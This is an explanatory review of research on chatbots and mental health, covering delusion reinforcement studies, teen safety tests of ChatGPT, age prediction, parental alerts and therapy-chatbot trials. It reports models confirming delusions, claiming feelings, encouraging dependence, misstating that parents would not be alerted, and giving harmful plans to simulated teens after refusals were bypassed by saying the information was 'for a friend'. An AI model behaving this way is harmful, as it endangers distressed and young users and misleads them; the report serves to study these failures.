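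The researchers developed 30 fictional people from 40 real cases. Their delusions concerned a sentient or godlike AI, emotional dependence on an AI, or a spiritual revelation. A language model played each person for 16 turns, becoming more distressed until it disclosed self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an intention to hurt others in the last four. The full study produced 4,200 conversations with six models. Another language model judged whether each reply confirmed the delusion, enabled harm or directed the user to professional or social support, which counted as a safety intervention. Its judgements on these three measures agreed well with those of human raters.

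When the user was delusional, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and the three smaller models (OLMo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B) did so in 53% to 61%.

The study's headline result, that delusional framing suppressed safety interventions by up to 4.5 times, comes from OLMo. In the last four turns of conversations where distress rose steadily, OLMo directed distressed users to help in 37.2% of its replies, but in only 8.3% when the users were also delusional. Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-8B also intervened less when the user was delusional, while GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B intervened more.

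The weaker models could still recognise the distress when the researchers told them to assess it before replying. They rated it as moderate in 93.6% to 100% of the last four turns without a delusion, and in 88.1% to 99.4% with one. This does not show that they would assess distress unprompted.

Whether a model intervened seemed to depend on whether it had accepted the user's premises. Longer runs of replies that accepted a premise were associated with fewer interventions among delusional users, but slightly more among users who were only distressed. Runs of replies that validated feelings were associated with fewer interventions in both groups. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that each unchallenged premise makes it harder for the model to break from the user's story in a crisis.

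The researchers then tried to improve the four open-weight models by asking them to assess distress before each reply. With users who were only distressed, this cut the odds of enabling harm to 0.36 times the usual level. With delusional users, that multiplier was 2.69 times higher, or about 0.97, so the benefit almost disappeared. The paper says that this remedy "backfires", but on this measure it stopped working rather than making matters worse.

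The likely reason is that the assessment covered only the user's suffering. It included no warning that the user's explanation might be false, so the model could keep offering comfort that accepted the delusion as true. In one example, a model correctly identified the distress and still enabled passive self-harm.

Of the seven alternatives to the ordinary prompt, only one significantly reduced the confirmation of delusions in delusional conversations. It had the model first assess whether the user was delusional, then write guidance on how to respond, and only then reply. This prompt did not raise interventions all the way to the level for users who were only distressed. It also depends on the model's ability to recognise a delusion, which varied widely. OLMo missed 80% of delusional messages, while Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of messages from users who were only distressed, an error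 that could lead a chatbot to treat them as delusional.

The simulated users reacted to each reply, so conversations under different prompts diverged. This makes the comparison between prompts less exact than it appears from the matched design. The study also left out persecutory delusions like Soelberg's.

### Longer conversations and newer models

Other multi-turn tests also show large differences between models. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), an early test with simulated users, every model reinforced delusions to some degree. On average, the models offered a safety intervention in only about 40% of the turns that needed one.

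*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested five models using a 116-turn conversation with a user who believed reality was a computer simulation. 404 Media reported that GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro were the riskiest, and that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better.

Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent the same 30 messages to 15 models, one message a day, in late 2025. The user in the messages began with work stress and questions about online tracking, then gradually became psychotic. Four models never treated the messages as a sign of a possible mental health problem: Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two versions of GPT-5.1 consistently treated them as one from the fourth week at the latest, but never advised the user to step away from the chatbot, even though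 the user's delusions had come to include AI itself.

A chatbot can also react too soon. On day 3, Claude Haiku 4.5 told the user to stop talking to it and seek professional help, when they had mentioned only a bad night and thoughts of being watched through their devices. Sterna and colleagues argue that this leaves no room to reassure the user or help them examine the idea. Claude Opus 4.5 came closer to what a clinician might do, remaining supportive but advising the user to step away on 23 of the 30 days. The user's messages were fixed in advance, so the test could not show how a user would have reacted to this advice.

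*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations instead of a simulated user. It took 589 excerpts from the logs of 18 people who had experienced delusional spirals and had newer models write the chatbot's next reply to each. The table shows how often these replies contained two kinds of worrying behaviour. Delusional behaviour includes endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient, and relationship behaviour includes expressing romantic interest in the user.

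| Source of the replies | Delusional behaviour | Relationship behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original conversations | 86.2% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 36.0% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% |

The original conversations are a misleading baseline because the researchers selected excerpts in which the chatbot had behaved badly. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, but it did much better when retested. Comparing GPT-5.4 with the retested GPT-4o is fairer and still shows a large improvement. GPT-5.4 also discouraged self-harm or violence in 63.2% of the relevant cases, compared with 25.0% in the original conversations.

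Newer and larger models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.7 showed relationship behaviour in 27.0% of replies, about twice the rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning made little difference. In one case, a Qwen model wrote in its reasoning that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that it could be "alive" within the story through the user's love.

The excerpts contained at most 20 messages, so the researchers also tested the model with more of the earlier conversation. With 350 additional messages, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of cases where a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%.

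## Children and teenagers

Research on adolescent development gives reasons why a 14-year-old who tells a chatbot about a crisis may be at greater risk than an adult. The brain systems that restrain impulses keep maturing into the twenties, after the systems that respond to reward have matured, so a teenager is more likely to act on a feeling before it passes. Teenagers also care intensely about being accepted, and they have had few close relationships to compare with a companion that is never tired, busy or hurt. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, quotes the paediatrician Jenny Radesky, who thinks teenagers are more sensitive to chatbots that seem to have feelings because "feeling understood and belonging are powerfully rewarding" at their age. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reports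 that 13- and 14-year-olds were significantly more likely than older teenagers to trust a chatbot's advice, citing research by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media and technology for families.

Campbell, Babb and colleagues, in *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, cite a 2023 national survey in which 20% of American high school students said they had seriously considered suicide. They add that teenagers often ask for help indirectly, for instance by describing a made-up friend, and chatbots are weakest at recognising indirect signals.

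The link between adolescent development and harm from chatbots is mostly inferred. Psychologists learned about teenagers' impulsiveness and need for acceptance by studying how they behave with other people and in laboratory tasks. A chatbot's approval may affect a teenager much as a friend's does, but researchers would need to compare teenagers and adults using the same chatbot over months to show this.

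### Surveys of young people

The newest surveys all cover the United States, and their results depend heavily on what they ask. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had sought mental health advice from chatbots, based on a survey of 1,009 people in November 2025. The team's previous survey, reported in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice* (McBain, 2025), defined such advice as help "when feeling sad, angry, or nervous", and *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (Click2Houston, 2026) describes similar wording in the new one. With that wording, the 19.2% would include a student who asked how to calm down before an exam.

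Psychiatric News' *More than one in eight U.S. youth use AI chatbots* reports that the previous survey, which found 13.1%, ran in February and March 2025. The increase therefore took about nine months, though the comparison is slightly inexact because the earlier survey covered generative AI in general.

In the November survey, 42.8% of the young people who had sought advice from a chatbot did so at least monthly, and 91.7% found it somewhat or very helpful. Most (63.3%) had told nobody about it. The odds of seeking advice were 3.65 times as high among respondents aged 18 to 21 as among those aged 12 to 14, so the share of minors who had sought it must be lower than the 19.2% for all respondents. Respondents who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health were also more likely to use a chatbot, which suggests that many use it alongside professional care.

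Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. Among children who used any kind of AI, 37% had used it to discuss "feelings or personal problems", which is about 32% of all children surveyed. A quarter of those children sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people did. Children who felt lonely at least sometimes were more likely to discuss their feelings with AI than children who rarely felt lonely (45% against 31%). As in the surveys of adults, loneliness could be a cause or a result of these conversations, which Common Sense Media acknowledges.

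The best-known figure comes from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), which also found that half of teenagers used companions regularly. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reports that the survey questioned 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. The survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", and counted ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them this way. Robb, who co-wrote the survey, has shown its wording in a presentation. The wording excluded homework helpers, but its examples of companion use included chatting about "anything on your mind" and role-play with fictional characters. Three in four is therefore a poor estimate of how many teenagers have an artificial friend. According to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026), 33%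 of the companion users had at least once chosen AI over a person for a serious conversation.

### Tests by researchers posing as teenagers

In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns for stricter regulation of online platforms, published *Fake Friend* (2025), a test of ChatGPT. Researchers invented three 13-year-olds, one concerned with self-harm and suicide, one with eating disorders and one with drugs and alcohol. Altiorem's *Fake friend* describes conversations of up to two hours, based on 20 prompts for each persona. When ChatGPT refused, the researchers could often get an answer by saying that the information was for a friend or a presentation. *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky behaviour but then gave detailed plans, and that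 it would write a suicide letter to the child's parents if asked.

CCDH researchers sent each of the 60 prompts through the API 20 times and judged 638 of the 1,200 replies harmful, which gives the headline figure of 53%, according to CommBox's *Fake friend*. Because they used the API and not ChatGPT's website, a child with an account would not necessarily have met the same rate. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT provides links to crisis hotlines with such responses, that harmless conversations can shift into sensitive territory, and that it was developing better ways to detect distress (Education Week, 2025).

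In November 2025, Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm lab, which studies technology and mental health, found that chatbots handled explicit suicide prompts better than conversations in which the signs of illness were scattered (Common Sense Media, 2025). The chatbots missed these signs, which the testers called "breadcrumbs", and offered medical explanations or general advice when they should have urgently sent the teenager to a professional.

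Neither organisation is neutral. CCDH used its results to argue for bringing chatbots under online safety laws. Common Sense Media has backed legislation to ban companion chatbots for minors, according to a press release republished by the children's mental health organisation CHC. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media also takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. These interests are a reason to look closely at how the testers defined failure, but the replies they quote are still evidence of what the chatbots can produce.

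### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat

Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, after lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides. Giella (2026), in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, quotes the company as calling the measures "extraordinary steps" and more conservative than those of its peers. The ban prevents bad replies more reliably than a filter can, because the conversation never starts. But it doesn't protect children the company mistakes for adults, and it takes companions away from teenagers who may already be attached to them.

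It also left the company in possession of earlier conversations. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it hoped to find a buyer who would keep the platform running, and would close it otherwise. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, describes a $10 million bid from a company formed the day before. The bid placed no privacy limits on the buyer. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the terms of the auction, which was due on 1 December.

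### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and automatic age prediction in January 2026. On 18 August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and features for users it knows or suspects are aged 13 to 17. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promises safeguards on self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sexual content, and reminders to take breaks. Under OpenAI's rules for minors, the chatbot must also avoid romantic talk and must not foster emotional dependence or suggest that it is conscious or feels anything.

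TechRepublic reports that a November 2025 test of the earlier parental controls by the Family Online Safety Institute found weak age assurance, delays before settings took effect and exposure to risky content. The main test of the new version is *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), by the Youth AI Safety Institute, which is part of Common Sense Media. The institute had been testing ChatGPT on teenage accounts since July, so it could repeat the same prompts after the launch. It used more than 4,000 prompts in all.

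Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows what ChatGPT's replies to these prompts contained on accounts registered to a 13-year-old and linked to a parent.

| Content of the reply | Before launch | After launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
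| General medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

ChatGPT made 74% of necessary referrals, which is the basis for the institute's headline finding that it missed more than one in four. A reply that urged a child to tell their mother counts as a miss if it named no service or professional. ChatGPT was almost as likely to miss a referral before the launch.

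The fall in hotline referrals is more worrying because it extended to suicide and self-harm, where the share of replies naming a hotline dropped from 88% to 77%. On depression, it dropped from 63% to 3%. Before the launch, nearly all replies contained a question, often about the teenager's immediate safety, but afterwards only 13% did. Replies also became about half as long but harder to read, going from roughly an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade reading level.

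The institute's clinicians still thought much of the advice was sound, and some of it better than before. For example, ChatGPT refused to help a teenager hide signs of an eating disorder from her mother. But when a tester who had described hearing voices claimed it was a joke, ChatGPT agreed to remove the disclosures from its memory, although it also recommended talking to an adult.

The test cannot show that the teen settings caused these changes, because OpenAI may have altered the underlying model between July and September. The institute also did not measure how consistently its reviewers scored the replies. OpenAI told Fried (*Not safe for kids*, 2026) that its own, larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s. This increase would not contradict the institute's finding, since the number displayed could also rise if more teenagers had raised the subject.

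ChatGPT refused every direct request for romantic or sexual role-play, before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. It was less consistent about avoiding any suggestion that it had feelings. It named a favourite colour, and told one tester, "I'm glad our chats are something you enjoy." When a tester said that friends thought they talked to it too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It turned down a tester who declared a crush, but played the part of a partner when asked, "Are you cheating on me?" These replies were much the same before and after the launch, so OpenAI's rule seems to have changed the chatbot's behaviour very little. Teenagers can also turn up the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*.

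### How age prediction goes wrong

These protections apply fully only if ChatGPT treats the user as a minor. Age assurance means any method of establishing or estimating whether a user is a child. OpenAI asks for an age at sign-up, then uses a model to estimate it from signals such as the topics a user discusses, the times of day they are active and how long they have had the account.

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested this on accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never switched an account to the teen version. OpenAI told Fried that predicting a user's age can take up to two weeks because the system deliberately relies on several signals, and that users get some extra protection in the meantime.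 The system might therefore still have switched the accounts after the test ended. But OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) says that the company defaults to the under-18 version when it is unsure. That is hard to reconcile with leaving a self-declared 13-year-old in the adult version for days.

Any system that estimates age will mistake some minors for adults and some adults for minors, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Suppose, hypothetically, that minors hold 100 of every 1,000 accounts registered as adult. A system that catches 80% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults would miss 20 minors and restrict 45 adults. A stricter setting that catches 95% of the minors but wrongly flags 15% of the adults would miss 5 minors and restrict 135 adults.

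If the system mistakes a minor for an adult, the minor doesn't get the full teen protections and may see personalised advertising. An adult whom it wrongly flags as a minor gets a more restricted chatbot, perhaps just when they want to talk frankly about sex or suicide. They can leave the teen version only by proving their age to an outside verification company, and some adults will lack suitable documents or be unwilling to share them. For a chatbot with over a billion weekly users, even a 1% error rate among adults would affect millions of people.

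Koh (2026), in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*, argues for requiring age checks for all users. This would catch more children who lie about their age, but every adult would have to give up some privacy, as only users flagged by the system do now. A better compromise may be to apply the most important protections, such as refusing to give suicide methods, to users of all ages, so that fewer protections depend on estimating age correctly.

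### Parental alerts and privacy

Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off features such as memory and receive an alert if OpenAI's systems detect a serious risk. The parent and teenager must both agree to the link. The teenager can end it, but the parent is then told, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*. Parents cannot read the conversations.

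The Youth AI Safety Institute created more than a dozen linked accounts to see what would trigger an alert. Testers explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour, but no alert arrived. OpenAI replied that much of this testing took place before the accounts finished linking, which takes about three hours. The institute checked and found that some accounts had been linked for longer, but it did not publish how many.

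In its wider testing, the institute received four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Two came before the launch, one three hours and the other three days after the first disclosure of a crisis. The two after the launch each came within an hour. The institute infers that alerts depend on a history of such conversations and not on how serious a single disclosure is. Four alerts are too few to establish this, and accounts with a long history had also been linked for a long time, which might explain the alerts instead. Still, parents cannot rely on an alert, because some accounts that had finished linking produced none. The institute reports that some mental health apps designed for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure.

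A more sensitive alert system would notify more parents of real emergencies, but it would also report more teenagers who were never in danger. A teenager who expects to be reported may say less or open a second account claiming to be an adult. But most young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice tell nobody, so an alert may be the only way an adult finds out.

Alerts are most dangerous for a teenager who is unsafe at home. One of the institute's invented users, 14-year-old Amara, lives with an abusive father, and the testers had her warn ChatGPT that he would kill her if it contacted him. Her accounts triggered no alert, which the institute counted as a failure, but an alert could have put her in more danger if her father were the linked parent. A teenager whose parents would reject them for being gay faces a similar problem, because even an alert that omits the conversation can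 lead a parent to demand to see it.

One solution would be to let the teenager name another adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, and to have a trained person review any mention of abuse before an alert goes out. The chatbot also has to describe the alerts accurately. On one linked account, ChatGPT told a tester that it would not contact their parents, even though alerts were turned on.

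### Whether to bar minors from companion chatbots

Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* recommends that nobody under 18 use companion chatbots in their current form. Supporters of a ban can point to the developmental research and to makers' financial interest in keeping users attached. That interest conflicts with teenagers' need to practise handling disagreement and disappointment with other people. Supporters also have reason to doubt that gentler measures would be enough, since ChatGPT still sounded like a friend after OpenAI wrote rules against it. Waiting for conclusive evidence of harm would expose many more children to these chatbots. A product sold for companionship is easier to give up than one that also helps with homework.

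Ambrose (2026) opposes blanket bans and mandatory age verification in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, an analysis for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Ambrose argues that both repeat ineffective approaches to social media and could cut children off from useful tools, and favours parental controls, transparency and safeguards aimed at documented harms. A ban could also take support away from isolated teenagers, and some might move to products with fewer protections. Teenagers already use ChatGPT as a companion, so a law that covered only apps sold as companions would miss much of the behaviour that worries its supporters.

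The argument for banning chatbots for minors is stronger when the product offers them a romantic partner or pleads with them not to leave. Lawmakers could prohibit those features for minors on any chatbot, which would avoid having to define a companion chatbot. Companies would still need to know which users are children, and regulators would have to test the chatbots' replies as well as read the companies' rules.

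## Whether chatbots cause harm, and whether they help

A chatbot's reply may be good or poor without affecting the user's mental health. To learn whether chatbots make people more or less unwell, researchers need to estimate how the same people would have fared without using them.

As with loneliness, a link between chatbot use and depression could mean that use causes depression, that depression leads to use, that each contributes to the other, or that a third factor causes both. Distress leading people to use chatbots almost certainly explains part of the link. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, the Syracuse survey, people with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.71 times the odds of using AI for mental health support, after adjustment for other differences. People seek help for problems they already have, so the researchers would probably have found this link even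 if chatbots had no effect on mental health.

### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Case reports | That a sequence of events can happen | Doctors write up unusual cases, and there is no comparison |
| Chat logs | What the chatbot wrote, and in what order | They leave out the rest of the person's life |
| Health records | How often clinicians noticed a problem among their patients | Clinicians rarely ask about chatbots |
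| One-off surveys | Whether use and symptoms go together | They cannot show which came first |
| Repeated surveys | Whether use or symptoms changed first | People drop out, and a third factor may explain the change |
| Randomised trials | The average effect of the use that researchers assign | They are usually too small and short to detect rare harms |

Most of the evidence on delusions comes from case reports, chat logs and health records, so it shows what can happen better than how often it does. Randomised trials are best at showing what a chatbot causes, because chance decides who gets it and the groups should otherwise be alike. But if none of 100 participants comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by a common rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of participants. On a service with a million distressed users, 3% would be 30,000 people.

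### Suicides among hundreds of millions of users

The World Health Organization puts the world suicide rate at roughly 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, the number of deaths among the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in October 2025 would be:

800,000,000 × 9/100,000 = 72,000 a year, or nearly 1,400 a week

These deaths would occur even if ChatGPT had no effect on anybody. The true figure could be well above or below 72,000, because ChatGPT's users differ from the world population in age, sex and country. Most of the people who died would have used ChatGPT in their last week or two, because they used it every week. Some would have mentioned suicide to it, since people with suicidal thoughts often confide in whatever is available.

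If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 5%, it would cause 3,600 extra deaths a year, and if it lowered the risk by 5%, it would prevent the same number. In either case, journalists and lawyers could find dozens of people who died after long conversations with it. Nobody could list the people who are alive because of a chatbot, since a prevented death leaves no record. A list of deaths therefore cannot show whether chatbots raise the suicide rate.

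A transcript can be strong evidence about a single death. Investigators can establish that a faulty brake caused a particular car crash, even though thousands of people die in crashes whatever any one manufacturer does. In a chatbot case, they can look at whether the chatbot supplied information the person used, whether it talked them out of telling someone, and whether their plans changed after a particular reply. Medical records and witnesses can show whether the person was already getting worse.

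Adam Raine, an American 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT urged him to keep his suicidal thoughts secret from his family. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. Both accounts could be true. A long history of suicidal thoughts would make it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT, but people already in danger may also be the most affected by a bad reply.

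### The Therabot trial

The best-known evidence that chatbots help comes from Therabot, a purpose-built mental-health chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College have been developing since 2019. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 210 American adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder.

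The researchers randomly gave 106 people access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. For four weeks, the app prompted the first group every day to start a conversation. For another four weeks they could keep using it without prompts. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an appraisal of the trial, gives the changes on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that scores depression from 0 to 27:

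| Average fall in depression score | Therabot | Waiting list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After 4 weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 |
| After 8 weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 |

A fall of 5 points or more counts as clinically meaningful. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports a 51% reduction in depression symptoms among Therabot users, but this figure includes any improvement that would have happened without the chatbot. After eight weeks, people on the waiting list had improved more than half as much as the Therabot users, perhaps because people tend to answer advertisements for trials when they feel at their worst.

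After four weeks, Therabot users had also improved more than the comparison group, by 0.84 standard deviations on anxiety and 0.82 on worries about their weight. Researchers conventionally call 0.8 a large effect, but both estimates are imprecise. The true effect on anxiety could plausibly be anywhere from 0.38 to 1.30.

On average, participants sent Therabot 260 messages and spent about six hours with it. Individual message counts ranged from 1 to 1,557. Participants rated their trust in Therabot and their sense of working together with it about as highly as patients rate both with human therapists. Only seven people left the study.

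Staff checked all of Therabot's replies after it had sent them. They stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. That was manageable with 106 users, but a service with a million similar users would need about 264,000 such interventions over the same length of time. When Therabot detected suicidal thoughts, it showed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line.

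The Therabot trial compared the chatbot with a waiting list, which is a weak comparison. People who know they are getting treatment may feel better because they expect to, and people told to wait may put off helping themselves. National Elf Service adds that about 27% of the participants were receiving other treatment and most had a university degree. The trial is good evidence that Therabot helped these people more than waiting did, but it cannot show how much of the benefit came from therapy rather than from hope or attention.

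### Other trials and the pooled results

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared ChatGPT with ChatMind, a chatbot app that delivers a short, goal-focused form of therapy. They assigned 44 people to ChatMind, 60 to ChatGPT and 43 to no chatbot. Both chatbot groups were to hold three conversations a week for three weeks, and the ChatGPT group could talk about whatever was bothering them.

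ChatMind reduced PHQ-9 depression scores by 0.47 standard deviations compared with no chatbot, and ChatGPT reduced them by 0.44. Neither chatbot significantly improved anxiety, well-being or scores on a second measure of depression. ChatMind did not do significantly better than ChatGPT on any measure, and only 39% of its users completed all the sessions, compared with 62% for ChatGPT.

This result suggests that a general-purpose chatbot can sometimes ease mild depression. But the researchers planned the trial to detect only a very large effect, so it could easily have missed a real difference between the two products. They also excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment and recruited partly through an app owned by ChatMind's parent company.

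Other recent trials are less encouraging. *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) reports a trial of a maternal-health chatbot with 400 participants. After 12 months, the two groups differed by 0.23 points in depression and 0.10 in anxiety, neither of which was significant. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a purpose-built well-being app at several institutions, found no effect on depression, anxiety or stress. It attributes this partly to participants not being ill to begin with, and concludes that the app can still help people build resilience and a sense of belonging.

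Chatbots may do better in a narrow role inside an established treatment. Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) describes online therapy for social anxiety in which participants received feedback from either AI or a human. They expected to improve more with a human therapist, but their anxiety fell almost as much with AI.

Meta-analyses pool the results of many trials. Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, summarises a meta-analysis of 20 trials of generative AI chatbots. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, pooled ten trials of chatbots that teach people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* (2026) covers 11 trials, and *The use of chatbots as interventions for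 mental health conditions* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, cites a meta-analysis of 18 trials. The table gives the average effect in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean fewer symptoms, and brackets show the range of plausible values where available.

| Source | Trials | Depression | Anxiety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yesil | 20 | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.02) | −0.14 (−0.31 to 0.02) |
| Yuan and colleagues | 10 | −0.40 | No significant effect |
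| *Therapeutic Interaction Features* | 11 | −0.46 (−1.02 to 0.10) | Not covered |
| *The use of chatbots as interventions* | 18 | −0.26 (−0.34 to −0.17) | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) |

All four averages point to a benefit for depression, but it may be small. With a typical standard deviation of about 6 points on the PHQ-9, an effect of 0.21 is a difference of about 1.3 points out of 27. The meta-analysis that Yesil describes is the most relevant to current chatbots, but its result for depression was no longer statistically significant under a more cautious calculation. Of its 20 trials, 14 had a high risk of bias and two had a low risk. The trials reported little about safety, and few followed people for more than three months.

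The measured benefit of a chatbot also depends on what it is compared with. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (2026), a meta-analysis of trials with university students, found that chatbots reduced depression and anxiety by about 0.4 standard deviations compared with little or no help. They had no reliable advantage in the two comparisons with another conversational program. Some of the benefit may therefore come from putting a problem into words, however the program responds.

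### Why Therabot's results do not transfer to other chatbots

Therabot's developers trained it on expert-selected therapy dialogues, screened its users and monitored its replies. Commercial companion chatbots typically have none of these protections, and their makers may profit when users stay longer. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) quotes the Dartmouth team as saying that companion chatbots "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms".

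People also use these products differently outside trials. Therabot's users received daily prompts as part of a study, while someone at home may try a mental health app twice and forget it. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) notes that engagement with self-guided mental health products falls well below levels in trials. People can also use general-purpose and companion chatbots more than they would in a trial, since no researcher limits the conversation to ten minutes or notices when a user stays up all night.

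Companies also replace the model behind a chatbot without changing its name. Kuta and colleagues began their last round of recruitment in February 2025, before OpenAI released the unusually sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April. Their result for ChatGPT is weak evidence about that version or the models that have since replaced it.

Even Therabot's results apply only to supervised use. Heinz told Dartmouth that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". Therabot's success is a reason to test other chatbots, but their makers cannot cite it as evidence for their own products.

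### Chatbot use and symptoms in larger populations

The largest study of symptoms is *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 20,847 American adults in April and May 2025. About one in ten used AI every day, and 32.0% of these daily users had at least moderate depression, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. After adjustment for age, gender, education, income, ethnicity and type of area, daily users had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate depression.

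Differences in social media use did not explain the link with depression. The link was strongest among people aged 45 to 64, whose odds of depression were 1.54 times as high, and was not significant among those under 25 or over 64. Personal use was associated with depression, but use for work or school was not.

The average difference was modest. People who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher on the PHQ-9 than people who never used it, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. If AI caused the depression, one might expect the heaviest users to have the most symptoms, but these two estimates are too close to show whether it did.

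Perlis and colleagues had no information on earlier psychiatric diagnoses, which could affect both depression and AI use. They say depression leading people to use AI more would explain their results equally well. The survey also asked about AI use in general, so some daily users might have been using it for everyday tasks such as looking up recipes.

*Beyond Frequency* (2026), a study of Chinese university students, examined what they used AI for as well as how often they used it. Overall frequency of use had no link with depressive symptoms. Students who used AI for companionship had slightly more symptoms, but the association (0.039 on a standardised scale) was smaller than those for writing help (0.060) and programming (0.057). Programming with AI seems an unlikely cause of depression. Overwork might explain that link, and a similar unmeasured factor could also explain the link with companionship.

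Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the first survey tended to do so at the second. Heavier users at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being.

The links to well-being were tiny. Users whose intensity of use was one standard deviation above average at the start tended to remain heavy users, which was associated with well-being 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. Early use had no significant direct link with later well-being. The researchers measured later use, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey, so they cannot tell whether chatbots displaced friends or people with fewer friends turned to chatbots. They also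 lost 63% of their original participants, who may have fared better or worse than those who remained.

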